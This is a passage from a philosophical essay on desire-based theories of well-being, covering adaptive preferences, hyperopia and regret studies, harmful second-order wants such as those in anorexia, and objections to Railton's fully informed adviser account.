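Gilabert defends this kind of position in *Real Interests, Well-Being, and Ideology Critique*. A desire theorist can say that people's real interests follow their authentic and informed desires. Gilabert objects that this gets wrong how people explain a change of mind. If the deferential wife left her husband, she might say that independence would have been good for her even when she didn't want it. Most of Gilabert's examples are about work. Drawing on Elster, he notes that people may lower their aspirations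 to avoid the frustration of aiming at what they think they can't have. He also lists beliefs that reconcile people to bad jobs, such as that their worth depends on winning competitions, or that happiness depends mainly on a positive attitude. Someone who holds both beliefs and is miserable at work will wish she felt differently about her job, and may never ask for a different one. Ruth's wish could have a similar origin if her firm promotes only people who work past midnight.

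Calling someone's preference adaptive can also be an insult. Harriet Baber argued in 2007 that many of the women in such examples wanted more than they had and were choosing the best option open to them, so they hadn't adapted their preferences. A woman with no income may stay with a violent husband because leaving would make her destitute. An observer who took her silence for contentment would misread what she wants and underrate her judgement. Uma Narayan had warned in 2002 against treating women in patriarchal communities as dupes, since many clearly see the drawbacks of a custom such as veiling and follow it for its benefits.

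Adapting can also be sensible. Donald Bruckner argued in 2009 that adaptive preferences often give people good reasons to act. A climber who loses the use of her legs and comes to care more about wheelchair basketball than about mountains has changed what she wants because of what she can have, and her friends would be glad. It can help to look at what people do when their options improve. When a better job comes, a woman who was only making do will take it, but one who has come to think she deserves no better may not. A woman may also turn the job down because she likes her life.

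### Too much restraint

People with plenty of options can also endorse wants that are quite bad for them. Many people think better of thrift and hard work than of pleasure, and may wish they wanted to work more when they already work more than enough. In 2002, the marketing researchers Ran Kivetz and Itamar Simonson called this excessive farsightedness *hyperopia*. They found that some consumers who recognise the habit in themselves choose a luxury prize over cash of equal or greater value, to make sure they don't spend the money on necessities. These consumers seem to endorse indulgence but need help indulging.

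Kivetz and Keinan (2006) argued in *Repenting Hyperopia* that people regret restraint more as time passes, because guilt about indulgence fades while the sense of having missed out grows. In one experiment, described in an earlier draft of the paper, they asked 63 people in an airport and a city park to recall a time when they had to choose between work and pleasure. They randomly assigned each person to recall choosing either work or pleasure, and to recall a choice from either the past week or at least five years ago. Each person then rated their present regret from 1 (none) to 7 (a lot).

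| What the person chose | Average regret, choice made last week | Average regret, choice made at least five years ago |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Pleasure | 2.2 | 1.4 |

Guilt about choosing pleasure averaged 3.4 for recent choices and 1.7 for old ones, while the feeling of having missed out by choosing work averaged 2.9 for recent choices and 4.3 for old ones. But each group had only about sixteen people, and even the highest average regret was below the middle of the scale. Participants also picked their own memories, so the older choices may have been more regrettable from the start. Someone thinking back years for a time when they chose work may remember missing a wedding, while someone thinking back a week may only have missed a film.

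Another study in the draft avoided this problem by asking everyone about the same kind of period. Sixty-nine students thought about either the winter break that had just ended or the one a year earlier. They rated, on a five-point scale, whether they should have enjoyed themselves, travelled and spent more, and whether they should have studied, worked and saved more. Keinan and Kivetz subtracted the second set's average from the first's and got −0.5 for the recent break and +0.7 for the earlier one. So students looking back a week mostly wished they had been more responsible, while those looking back a year mostly wished they had had more fun. Twenty-four alumni, asked at a reunion about their winter breaks forty years before, favoured fun over responsibility more strongly than the students did. But the researchers didn't follow anyone over time, and people who attend reunions may be the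 ones whose studying led to success.

Keinan and Kivetz (2008), in *Remedying Hyperopia*, tested whether thinking about future regret changes what people choose. They entered 122 students in a lottery and let them pick the prize: a $30 drugstore voucher or a year's subscription to a nightlife and entertainment magazine. Some students first considered which choice they would regret more in ten years, and 68% of them picked the magazine. Others considered which they would regret more the next day, considered regret without being given a time, or did not consider regret. In each of these groups, 34% to 40% picked the magazine. Keinan and Kivetz think a longer view helps people notice that they are missing out on life. The question may also favour whatever is memorable, since few people will remember in ten years what they bought with a drugstore voucher.

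Other results are mixed. Kastner (2014), in *Let Your Older Self Decide*, a diploma thesis at the University of Vienna, ran a similar lottery online and largely reproduced the pattern. But when participants rated the prizes, thinking ten years ahead made the indulgent one more attractive only to people mainly concerned with avoiding losses and meeting obligations. Regret about food may also develop differently. Chun, Park and Thomas (2019), in *Cold Anticipated Regret versus Hot Experienced Regret*, found that people felt less regret right after eating unhealthy food than they did later.

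Psychologists have done more to test a related claim, that people regret their actions more in the short run and their failures to act more in the long run. FORRT's *The temporal pattern to the experience of regret*, an entry in its catalogue of replications, lists a 2022 attempt as mixed, because three studies supported the original finding with weaker effects and a fourth did not. According to the news site Silicon Canals, the field study of 2,600 people in Richardson and Gilovich's *A very public replication of the temporal pattern to people's regrets* (2023) found the shift over time again, but failures to act did not clearly dominate people's lifetime regrets. Keinan and Kivetz consider their effect separate because they found it whether they presented the indulgence as doing something or as not doing something, so these replications support it only indirectly.

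Regret can also mislead people about what was good for them. A woman who worked through her twenties may regret the holidays she didn't take and forget that the work paid for her house. A hedonist would want to know how much later pleasure the restraint made possible. A desire theorist has to decide whether a person's regret at sixty outweighs her resolve at twenty. The researchers never asked participants which wants they wished they had, so the link to second-order wants is an inference. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that people will always be glad, in the long run, that they followed the more disciplined of two wants.

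### Disorder and self-punishment

A person with anorexia nervosa eats dangerously little because she is intensely afraid of gaining weight. She may want food and want not to want it, much as Mimi does with heroin. In a 2011 analysis that pooled earlier studies, Jon Arcelus and colleagues estimated that people with anorexia die at almost six times the rate expected for their age and sex.

Someone with anorexia may endorse her illness even when she understands its dangers. In the early 2000s, the psychiatrist Jacinta Tan and colleagues interviewed ten young women with anorexia, most of whom understood their condition, its treatment and the risk of death. Some nevertheless cared more about being thin than about staying alive, and some thought of the illness as part of who they were. Their problem differs from Larry's, because telling them more about the dangers would not have changed what they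 valued. Treatment sometimes does change what patients value. Angela Guarda and colleagues (2007) found that among people admitted to hospital with eating disorders, nearly half of those who at first denied needing to be there changed their minds within two weeks.

All three theories can count the pain, the lost years and the lost friendships as harms. They differ over someone who has stopped feeling hungry and is, for the moment, proud and content. A hedonist or a desire theorist has to appeal to the harm still to come. A list theorist can say that she is already badly off, since health typically appears on lists of goods, according to the Happier Lives Institute's short guide *The philosophy of wellbeing*.

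Some people want a thing because it is bad for them. Richard Kraut described a man who feels so guilty about past crimes that he takes an arduous, boring and insignificant job to punish himself. If he stopped longing for a better life, the job would no longer be a punishment, so he must also have a second-order want to keep that longing and never satisfy it.

Getting the boring job is clearly bad for the man, even though he wants it. Heathwood (2005) argues in *The Problem of Defective Desires* that a desire theorist can agree. Being bored means wanting to be doing something else, so every day at work frustrates many of the man's desires. The only desire it satisfies is his desire to be badly off. Satisfying that desire is good for him in itself, but the frustrations must outweigh it, because otherwise he wouldn't be badly off.

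A paradox arises if the man's desire to be badly off is stronger than his frustrated desires combined. Suppose at some moment he has two frustrated desires of intensity 3, and also wants, with intensity 10, to have well-being below zero. A simple desire theorist calculates his well-being by adding the intensity of each satisfied desire and subtracting that of each frustrated one.

- If he is badly off, his strong desire is satisfied, and his well-being is −3 − 3 + 10 = 4. That is above zero, so he is not badly off.
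- If he is not badly off, the desire is frustrated, and his well-being is −3 − 3 − 10 = −16. That is below zero, so he is badly off.

Let *F* be the total intensity of his other frustrations and *d* the strength of his desire to be badly off. If he is badly off, his well-being is *d* − *F*, which is below zero only when *d* is smaller than *F*. So the theory gives a consistent answer if his troubles outweigh his self-hatred, but not otherwise.

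Heathwood replies that desire theorists did not create this puzzle. If someone's only desire is that none of his desires be satisfied, that desire is satisfied if and only if it isn't, whatever well-being consists in. Everyone needs a solution to this, perhaps that nobody can have such a desire, and the desire theorist can use the same one. A critic may answer that a man who hates himself and wants to be badly off doesn't seem impossible. A hedonist can work out how well off he is by adding up his pleasures and pains.

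### Self-sacrifice

People can also want what is worse for them without being ill or mistaken. Heathwood (2019) discusses an example from the philosopher Justin Gosling in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* A man who has worked all morning longs for a country walk, but he gets a note from a deeply depressed acquaintance who depends on his company. With a sinking heart, he goes to visit. Suppose he also wishes he were the sort of person who wanted to go, though he knows that such a person would give up many more walks. He isn't mistaken about his own good, but he cares about other things too.

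Mark Overvold used cases of sacrifice against desire theories in 1980. His example was a father who kills himself so that his life insurance will pay for his children's education. As Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being*, explains, the argument depends on assumptions that Overvold left unstated. Spelled out, it goes roughly like this:

1. Someone who sacrifices himself acts voluntarily, and he knows that another option would be better for him.
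2. People who act voluntarily do what they most want to do.
3. If well-being consists in getting what one wants, then what a well-informed person most wants to do is best for him.
4. So if desire theories are true, nobody can knowingly sacrifice himself.

Heathwood rejects the third step. He thinks the best option for a person is the one that leaves them with the greatest balance of satisfied over frustrated desires, and the father gives up decades of satisfied desires by dying. His answer doesn't cover small sacrifices. Suppose you let a friend have the last slice of pizza, crave it all evening and never wish you had chosen differently. You got what you preferred and lost no future satisfactions, yet you seem to have acted against your own interest.

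Heathwood deals with the pizza by separating two senses of "want": being disposed to try to get something, and finding that it genuinely appeals to you. On his view, only wants of the second kind affect well-being, and eating the slice was what appealed to you. Mariqueo-Russell doubts that this covers every sacrifice, since a parent may be really enthusiastic about a sacrifice that protects her children, and also points out that people with mild anhedonia, who feel little enthusiasm for anything, still seem to have wants that matter to how their lives go. An alternative is that desires don't always move people in proportion to their strength. You might then act on a weak desire to be generous and frustrate a stronger one for pizza.

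It can be hard to tell a sacrifice from a harmful want by listening to the person. The deferential wife might say that she gives up a lot for her husband and is glad to. The difference is that she thinks her interests count for less than his, while Gosling's visitor only thinks that his acquaintance's need is greater that afternoon. Changing the visitor's wish would override his values for the sake of his comfort.

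### Restricting the wants that count

Desire theorists could try to avoid the harmful cases by counting only some wants. The usual argument for doing so uses Parfit's example of an imaginary drug, which gives no pleasure but makes you wake each morning craving another injection, which you can always have. The craving hurts only if you leave it unsatisfied for an hour, and the rest of your day goes on as before.

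Suppose the morning desire has intensity 8, and you also wish, with intensity 3, that you weren't addicted. Each day you satisfy the first desire and frustrate the second. A theory that adds up all your desires then implies that each day of addiction makes your life better by 5. Parfit found this implausible and thought few people would agree to become addicted.

One response is to count only desires that you want to have. You don't want the craving, so satisfying it with injections doesn't count. Parfit preferred to count only *global* desires, those about a whole life or a large part of it, such as the desire not to live as an addict.

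Both restrictions exclude too much. They imply that nothing could make life go well or badly for a dog, or for a person who lives in the moment and never considers what she wants to want. Heathwood mentions that one could ask what whole life such a person would prefer if she had a preference, but this replaces her actual wants with idealised ones. The philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer have also questioned why a desire about one's whole life should always override smaller ones. The Happier Lives Institute describes a further objection from Michael Plant, that if only the desires people choose for themselves count, they could make their lives go superbly by choosing desires that are trivial to satisfy, such as the desire to have hair.

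The restrictions also have bad results when the second-order or whole-life want is itself the problem:

| Person | If all actual wants count | If only wants the person wants to have count | If only whole-life wants count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parfit's addict | The addiction benefits him | The injections add nothing | He is better off without the drug |
| Larry | A relationship with Ted could be very good for him | Satisfying his attraction to Ted adds nothing while he rejects it | A life without Ted is best, if that is the life he wants |
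| A woman with anorexia | Hunger and illness count against starving herself | Eating when hungry adds nothing | A short, thin life could be best |
| The deferential wife | She is well off if she is content | She is well off | She is well off |

Counting only the wants a person endorses works for Parfit's addict because his second-order want is sensible. But because Larry's second-order want isn't sensible, the same rule discounts the want whose satisfaction might make him happy.

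### Counting every actual want

Heathwood would count first-order and second-order desires alike, and desires about this afternoon as well as desires about a whole life. In his 2005 paper, he defends this by distinguishing what is bad in itself from what is bad *all things considered*, once its effects are included. Suppose you are thirsty and drink from a river that you don't know is polluted. You get sick, and the illness frustrates many of your desires. For the first few minutes, though, you are better off than if you hadn't drunk, because your thirst is quenched and you aren't yet ill. Satisfying your thirst was good in itself but bad all things considered, so a desire theorist can explain the harm without excluding the desire.

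The same reasoning covers many harmful second-order wants. If Larry lost his attraction to men, he would satisfy a strong wish, which would benefit him somewhat. But trying to lose it deprives him of companionship and sex, which may be a much greater loss. If Ruth came to want late nights, she would satisfy a wish and gain a new desire that she could satisfy every evening. But she would frustrate her desires to feel well and to be patient with her children. Heathwood also thinks that calling a desire "inauthentic" makes sense only if it means that the desire conflicts with many of the person's other desires.

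Parfit's addict is harder to explain this way, because the drug has no bad effects. Heathwood's 2019 paper relies on genuine appeal. If the addict injects himself without any enthusiasm, the injections don't benefit him. If he looks forward to them and likes how they make him feel, they resemble a new food or hobby with no drawbacks. Heathwood accepts that they would then be good for him, even if he wished he weren't addicted. Similarly, someone who loves a soap opera but wishes she had better taste may still benefit from watching it.

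Heathwood thinks the same is true of taste in general. He imagines enjoying the background music in a dentist's waiting room while his twin listens to Mozart with equally strong desire and equal pleasure. He thinks the twin is no better off, despite having better taste. Cultivating better taste might help someone if it gave her stronger desires or kept her interested for longer. But a person who will never be able to afford concert tickets is probably better off with a taste for background music. So wanting to want finer things can be bad for someone even when she is right that they are finer.

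In 2005, Heathwood judged the simple version of desire theory probably false, but for a different reason: it counts desires about things that never affect the person's life, such as the recovery of a stranger she met once. His defence against harmful desires works best when those desires frustrate the person's other desires. But if the deferential wife has adapted completely, and no better life would satisfy her more, Heathwood has to say that she is well off. He could add, with Hill, that she fails to value her own rights, or that her husband treats her unjustly. Nussbaum and Gilabert would object that she is also worse off herself.

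If Heathwood is right, Ruth's wish to want late nights matters to her good only in proportion to its strength, like any of her other desires. To decide whether to encourage it, an assistant would have to find out what else she wants and how much of that she would lose.

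## What a fully informed self would want you to want

Heathwood counts every want and expects the sensible ones to outweigh the harmful ones. Many desire theorists would rather correct the wants before counting them. Someone who reaches for a glass of bleach because he thinks it is water needs to know that it is bleach. The best-known revision of the desire theory therefore counts what people would want if they knew enough and thought clearly.

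### Sidgwick and Brandt

In *The Methods of Ethics* (first published 1874), Henry Sidgwick considered the proposal that a man's future good is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of everything he could do and imagined them fully. The second condition matters because a smoker can recite the risk of lung cancer without picturing the disease. Sidgwick did not build his own theory on this proposal. *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (Sumner, 1996) counts him among the classical hedonists, alongside Bentham and Mill.

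Richard Brandt turned the idea into a procedure a person could try. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he described "cognitive psychotherapy", in which someone repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at moments when they can affect what she wants. He called a desire rational if it would survive this process and irrational if it would fade. No therapist praises or scolds her, because Brandt wanted only the facts to influence her desires. Ruth, for instance, might picture her blood-pressure readings and her children's faces at breakfast each time she wishes she liked working late. If the wish would eventually fade, it is irrational by Brandt's test. But a desire formed in childhood might be so entrenched that no fact could change it, and the test would then count it as rational.

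Simply counting what an informed person wants for herself raises a further difficulty. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (Muehlhauser and Williamson, 2013) gives the example of someone who wants to see a film and would benefit from looking up when it starts. Her fully informed self doesn't want to look up the time, because she already knows it.

### Railton's adviser

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, avoided this difficulty by treating the informed self as an adviser. Start with an actual person, A. Give him complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and faultless reasoning about how to achieve his ends. Railton called the result A+. He did not ask what A+ wants for himself. He asked what A+ would want A to want, or more generally to seek, if A+ were to find himself in A's actual condition and circumstances. In outline:

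$$X \text{ is good for } A \iff A^{+} \text{ would want } A \text{, placed as } A \text{ is, to want or seek } X$$

Railton was defining well-being, not moral goodness. His definition does not directly give A+ better ends than A has. A+ reasons faultlessly only in the *instrumental* sense, meaning that he picks good means to whatever he wants.

Railton's example is Lonnie, who feels miserable while travelling in a foreign country. He has an upset stomach and craves milk because it is familiar. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated, which people often can't tell from how they feel. Lonnie-Plus, his fully informed self, knows that he is dehydrated, that milk is hard to digest and would make him worse, and that clear liquids would quickly help. He also knows that feeling physically better would ease Lonnie's homesickness, and how distasteful Lonnie would find the clear liquids. Lonnie-Plus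 might therefore want Lonnie to want clear liquids rather than milk, or at least to drink them. If so, clear liquids are good for Lonnie, although he doesn't want them.

Lonnie-Plus has a second-order want, because he wants Lonnie to want something. Lewis's definition of value has a similar structure, since it appeals to what people would desire to desire under ideal conditions. But the adviser's second-order want may differ greatly from any that the actual person has. Lonnie may be glad that he craves milk. Ruth wishes she wanted to work past midnight, while Ruth-Plus, who knows what another year of five-hour nights would do to her, may want her to want sleep. On Railton's account, Ruth-Plus's view determines what is good for Ruth. Much of the account's appeal is that it can overrule a want that Ruth endorses, without relying on a list of things that are good for everyone.

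Railton thought that facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and surroundings make clear liquids good for him. The same facts explain why Lonnie-Plus would want him to want them, but the liquids are not good for Lonnie because Lonnie-Plus would want this. Railton compared a perfectly informed physicist who judges that a sample of uranium has a one-in-five chance of decaying at a certain rate. She judges this because it is true, and her judgement does not make it true. Facts of this kind can also explain how people fare. Tad, another dehydrated traveller, happens to want clear liquids, drinks them and perks up, while Lonnie stays listless.

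### A marriage and an illness

*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) describes a woman who wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. Railton's account handles her case well. She presumably wants to marry him because she wants a happy life with someone. Her informed self can foresee the unhappy years, and so wants the actual woman to stop wanting this marriage. Information corrects her desire because it depends on a further aim, which marrying him would frustrate.

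Some wants may not depend on a further aim in this way. Sobel (2017), in *How to be a Subjectivist*, mentions Allan Gibbard's example of an anorexic whose preferences are perfectly coherent and who cannot stand being plump enough to stay alive. Her informed self would know how it feels to recover. That might dissolve her horror of gaining weight, as treatment sometimes does. If it didn't, nothing else in Railton's recipe would, since starving is an efficient way to stay thin and her reasoning about means is in order. Her informed self, imagining herself in the same position, might then want her to go on wanting to starve. (Larry's case could go either way, since his disgust might outlast any factual mistake.)

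Railton saw that his account could have unwelcome results. He suggested that we often dislike a desire because it is cruel or philistine, and that we should say so instead of insisting that satisfying it could never be good for anyone. He thought some people might by nature need rather unappetising things to flourish. This answer is reasonable for a philistine but much harder to accept for Gibbard's anorexic, because the objection to her desire is that it is bad for her, not that it is cruel or philistine.

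Sobel, who defends a view of this kind, thinks its supporters must either show that such people would change their minds or explain why our intuitions about them are unreliable. Neither task is easy. The desire theory most needs idealisation when a want is deep and harmful, which is also when it is hardest to predict how information would affect it.

### Can one mind know every life?

To advise Ruth about her career, Ruth-Plus has to compare the lives open to her, including some very unlike the one she has. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that this makes the whole approach unworkable. Connie Rosati made a similar argument the following year. Put together, it runs roughly as follows:

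1. Nobody can properly judge certain lives without experiencing them.
2. To appreciate such a life from the inside, a person has to have a certain character.
3. Having that character can prevent her from appreciating a very different life.
4. So no single person can appreciate all the lives she has to compare.

In a review of Rosati's paper, Norlin (1995) explains the third step by comparing a choice of ice cream with a choice of character. Choosing liquorice over peach doesn't change a person's tastes, but someone choosing between being considerate and being stubbornly insensitive is deciding whether to develop certain feelings or smother them. An adviser who could fully appreciate both would have to keep changing personality, and would have no settled one from which to prefer either.

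One reply denies the first step. Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, a survey of replies to Sobel, includes a 2006 dissertation by Anton Tupa, who doubted that knowing what something is like is important for evaluating it. An adviser might know many facts about a life without living it, such as that Ruth would be cheerful on three hundred days of the year as a teacher and on only sixty as a partner in her firm. These facts seem enough to recommend teaching, but only if someone has already decided that cheerful days are what matters. That decision assumes part of an answer to what makes a life good, which the adviser was supposed to supply.

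Heathwood and Eden Lin avoid the comparison by scoring each life separately on its balance of satisfied over frustrated desires. If teaching scored 60 and partnership 40, teaching would be better for Ruth, and nobody would have to hold both lives in mind. This answers Sobel well, but it drops the adviser instead of defending her, and it brings back the actual wants that Railton hoped to correct.

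Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that such an adviser is very hard to imagine, not that she is impossible. Gwern similarly complains that critics treat human limits as limits on any mind. That may be right, but the more we expand Ruth-Plus's mind to hold every life, the less she resembles Ruth, and the harder it becomes to say why her wants should count as Ruth's.

### The order of learning

Suppose the adviser experiences the lives one after another. After forty years as a nun, she will experience life as a nightclub owner differently than she would have at twenty. Forty years of running a nightclub would likewise change how she experienced life as a nun. Even ten lives can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, and different orders might leave her with different preferences.

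Sobel considered wiping the adviser's memory after each life, so that she came fresh to the next, and restoring all the memories at the end. He thought this wouldn't work either. Suddenly remembering a life is unlike living it, especially for someone who now remembers hundreds of others, so she might misjudge what she had felt at the time. Regaining so many memories at once might also drive her mad. We could stipulate that she stays sane, but perhaps nobody enough like the actual person would stay sane.

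Railton suggested that we can often tell how one new belief would change someone's desires, and that we could work out the effect of full information by adding such changes together. He admitted that this works only if the order in which the beliefs are added makes no difference, which he called "a big 'if'". He also noted that informing a person may disturb the wants we are trying to discover, much as asking people about their preferences can change those preferences.

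The best reply is to accept that some comparisons have no answer. Suppose an adviser samples three lives, as an accountant, a teacher and a mountain guide, in each of the six possible orders. Whatever the order, she ends up ranking teaching above accountancy. After four of the orders she ranks guiding above teaching, and after the other two she ranks teaching above guiding. On this view, teaching is better for her than accountancy, but neither teaching nor guiding is better than the other.

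Disagreement among advisers is not quite the same as a tie, which Railton explicitly allowed. If the two lives were exactly tied, adding £100 a year to a guide's pay would make guiding better. When advisers disagree, the same addition may not change any of their minds. Some gaps of this kind are probably acceptable in a theory of well-being, since ordinary people also find certain careers impossible to rank. Sobel's objection would be serious if the gaps were very common, but nobody knows how common they would be.

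The adviser also changes with time. Ruth-Plus at forty may disagree with Ruth-Plus at seventy, and picking one of them seems arbitrary. Muehlhauser and Williamson, who were interested in how an AI could estimate people's values, borrow the philosopher Nick Bostrom's proposal to imagine a parliament in which many informed versions of a person vote and trade. This produces a single verdict without requiring any member to remember every life. But members may then misjudge lives they haven't led, and the result depends on who gets a seat. Muehlhauser and Williamson defend the parliament only as a way of finding out roughly what is good for someone, and grant that it may fail as an account of what her good is.

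### An adviser who looks down on you

Sobel's last worry is that Ruth-Plus, with her perfect knowledge and boundless imagination, might conclude that Ruth would be better off dead. We might think life after a severe brain injury is hardly worth living because we compare it with the life we have now, and Ruth-Plus might see Ruth's whole life the same way.

This objection seems answerable. Ruth-Plus would be judging Ruth's life by how far it falls short of her own, and people who compare this way tend to feel a loss more keenly than an equal gain. A clear-thinking adviser should notice that distortion. Ruth-Plus also knows exactly how Ruth experiences her life, including how much Ruth would enjoy a good night's sleep. In any case, Railton asks what Ruth-Plus would want if she were in Ruth's position, where she would lack her exceptional powers and not miss them.

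An informed self who is indifferent to his actual self, or dislikes him, is harder to deal with. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, imagines an informed self who wants a life of leisure for himself and a life of hard work for his actual self. We would think the informed self perversely wanted the actual man to suffer, not that hard work was good for him. Railton's account works only if the informed self has some goodwill towards the actual self, and knowing all the facts doesn't guarantee goodwill.

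Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would make the definition of well-being circular because, as Shemmer points out, to be benevolent towards someone is to aim at her well-being. Railton can reply that his adviser needs only self-interest, because he is choosing what he himself would want in the actual person's place. Railton conceded, though, that an adviser may be psychologically unable to set his present desires aside when he imagines himself in that place.

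Railton's definition may also fail to separate a person's own good from what he wants for others. In Overvold's example, a father dies so that his children can have the insurance money. He might make the same choice with perfect information, since his informed self would love the children too and would want him to want the sacrifice. Railton's definition would then imply that dying for them was good for him, but most of us would say that he gave up his own good for theirs. To get the right answer, we would have to ask what his informed self would want him to want *for his own sake*, and that phrase seems to bring the idea of well-being back into the definition.

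### A self with another character

Rosati's second objection would apply even if the perfect adviser were possible. She argued that what is good for a person must connect with what that person cares about, and an adviser may care about different things. Norlin's summary gives the example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser needs empathy to understand how this feels to the friends, but the woman may have so little empathy herself that she is unmoved to hear that an empathetic version of her disapproves. Norlin adds that someone who hates chocolate need not order the chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving self wants her to.

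Shemmer offers a more disturbing case. A gay man's informed self has tried a relationship with a woman, and the experience has left him disgusted by homosexuality. He knows that marrying a woman would not make the actual man happy as he is now, but he can't bear the man's attraction to men and wants him to start losing it. The experience changed the informed self in a way that no fact required. It is hard to see why the gay man should accept that what this stranger wants for him is good for him.

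David Velleman's work suggests that there may be many such strangers to choose from. In *Brandt's Definition of Good* (1988), he pointed out that the same facts can move people differently depending on how they represent them. Ruth might learn about the effects of lost sleep from a table of risks, a novel or a film about someone's stroke. All three could be accurate and vivid but might leave her with different desires. The requirement of full information doesn't specify which to use, and using all of them brings back the problem of order.

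Defenders have answered Rosati in different ways. Beaulieu (1997) argues that a person's ideals are already part of what motivates her. If the blunt woman would like to be kinder, her empathetic adviser speaks for something she cares about now. This is plausible for people with such an ideal, but it doesn't help with a woman who is content to be blunt. Sarch (2010) goes further and rejects Rosati's premise that a thing can be good in itself for someone only if she is capable of caring about it.

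Sarch's reply is awkward for Railton, because one attraction of basing well-being on wants is that it keeps a person's good from being foreign to her. In a companion paper, *Facts and Values* (1986), Railton wrote that a view on which someone's good might not engage him at all would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good", but he required only that it would engage the person if he were "rational and aware". Railton thinks a connection with the person under perfect conditions is enough, while Rosati thinks the connection matters under ordinary good conditions, when the person is calm and has the information actually available.

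According to Shemmer, Rosati concedes that an informed self can have authority over us if its standpoint answers the concerns that made us seek a better view. Lonnie-Plus meets this condition because Lonnie wants to know whether milk will settle his stomach. But the gay man's informed self may not meet it when he recommends giving up men, since the man may never have asked whether he should.

### What an adviser could reasonably want

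Shemmer's own argument starts from the fact that the adviser wants me to *want* something. Suppose I am about to drink from a glass that I think contains gin, but it really contains bitter lemonade, which I dislike. My informed self wants me to want not to drink it. Shemmer considers several possibilities for what exactly she hopes will happen in my head.

- She wants the new desire simply to appear. This would be a bizarre thing to wish on someone, because the desire would make no sense to me, given what I believe about the glass.
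- She wants me to have the desire after I learn everything she knows. But then I would be just like her, and Railton's reason for separating us was that what suits her may not suit me.
- She wants me to have the desire after I learn that she wants me to have it. This gives me a route to the desire but doesn't tell her which desires she should want me to have.
- She wants me to have only desires that it would be rational for me to adopt on learning of her advice. She must be able to justify them, if not to me then to someone I have good reason to trust.

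Shemmer thinks only the last reading gives a workable account. It handles the easy cases, since I could check what is in the glass. But suppose I have only tasted chocolate ice cream, and my informed self has found she prefers vanilla. Her experience caused her preference without justifying it, so on Shemmer's view she can't offer me an argument for vanilla. Or suppose I want to see a decent action film, but I would have enjoyed a drama far more if I had been in the mood for one. Nothing I could learn beforehand would give me a reason to change my mind. Most people would say that the vanilla and the drama would have been better for me. Shemmer concludes that we must give up either Railton's account or our intuitions about cases like these.

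This argument has two weak points. First, Railton said that the adviser could want Lonnie to want *or seek* clear liquids, so she could hope that I order the vanilla without hoping for a sudden, groundless craving. Second, an adviser could earn my trust. If she had correctly predicted my reaction to fifty new foods, I could reasonably follow her on the fifty-first, even though I couldn't inspect her experience. Shemmer would answer that this assumes I want to enjoy my food, and that desire theorists are not entitled to an independent notion of enjoyment. But people do want to enjoy things, and a desire theorist can count that desire like any other.

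Shemmer's harder example is a man who loathes gay people until his informed self spends two weeks on an island with one and comes back transformed. The informed self wants the man to change too. We may agree that he would be happier without his hatred, but the change would serve no particular desire of his, and he would think his informed self had gone mad. His informed self's good record of advice about ice cream would probably not persuade him. In both this case and the gay man's, information changes a person without giving his earlier self a reason to follow, but we side with the informed self here and with the actual self in the gay man's case. We seem to judge the cases differently because we think hatred is bad for people and love is good for them.

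Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, presses a related point about things that are good in themselves rather than as a means. David is miserable in a foreign country and doesn't know that there is a music festival near his apartment. Would his informed self want him to want to go? Zhuang sees three possible answers and finds a problem with each:

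- If nobody but the informed David can tell, then what is good for David rests on an unexplained personal desire, and the account goes in a circle.
- If we can tell because David already loves music, then his good depends on his present state of mind. That is too subjective for Railton, and it leaves out people who would love music but have never heard any.
- If we can tell because David would love music once fully informed, this gives him no reason to go now, since he may feel nothing when he gets there.

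The first problem is less serious than Zhuang suggests. We don't know what David's informed self would want, but that doesn't show there is no fact about it. And the informed self reports what he wants, not what he already believes to be good. The third problem doesn't account for the adviser taking David as he is. Railton included a person's existing tastes, and his ability to acquire new ones, among the facts that determine his interests. The adviser has no reason to send David to the festival if he would be bored all evening. But if he would be dancing after twenty minutes, it isn't strange to say that the festival would be good for him, though he can't see it yet. This still leaves Rosati's question about the cases where David would have to become a different person to enjoy it.

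### Settling for less information

Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, responds to many of these difficulties by lowering the standard for what people must know and how well they must reason. He distinguishes the preferences people actually have, the *informed* preferences they are able to form with accurate information and careful judgement, and the *ideal* preferences they would have with complete information and unlimited powers of thought. He calls the ideal version of the theory untenable and defends the informed one. Having an informed preference doesn't require having lived a thousand lives, and how much a person needs to know can vary with the choice.

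One of Fumagalli's examples is a method from the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. It counts one option as unambiguously better for someone than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available. If Ruth never watches a third hour of videos when she could sleep, whatever the time and wherever her phone is, the method counts sleep as better for her. But if she chooses videos when she is in bed and sleep when she plans her evening at noon, the method doesn't rank them. An economist could disregard one of those choices only by showing that it was based on a mistake, such as thinking it was ten when it was midnight.

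This theory is more practical than Railton's because nobody has to guess what an imaginary being would think, but it also corrects fewer harmful desires. Some of the women with anorexia whom Tan interviewed might meet a modest standard of information and still put thinness before survival. Ruth already knows how little she sleeps. If she has thought about it carefully and still wishes she wanted to work late, her wish might meet the standard too.

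Philosophers such as Richard Kraut and Daniel Hausman object that a thing is not good for someone just because she prefers it, however well informed she is. Fumagalli replies that most cases are not controversial, and that people who satisfy well-informed and consistent preferences tend to do better than people who satisfy confused ones. Both points may be true, but they would also be true if informed preferences were only good *evidence* of what benefits people, which is all that Hausman grants. David Enoch bases a general challenge to idealisation on a closely related distinction.

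### What more information would not settle

Suppose the adviser could be as powerful as we like, with unlimited memory and no risk of madness. Sobel's worries about amnesia would then be much weaker, and so would the complaint that learning about every life would take too long. Such an adviser could also predict Ruth's reactions well enough to earn her trust, which would meet much of Shemmer's demand for evidence. These practical problems matter a great deal to anyone who has to give real advice, but they don't show that Railton was wrong about what a person's good is.

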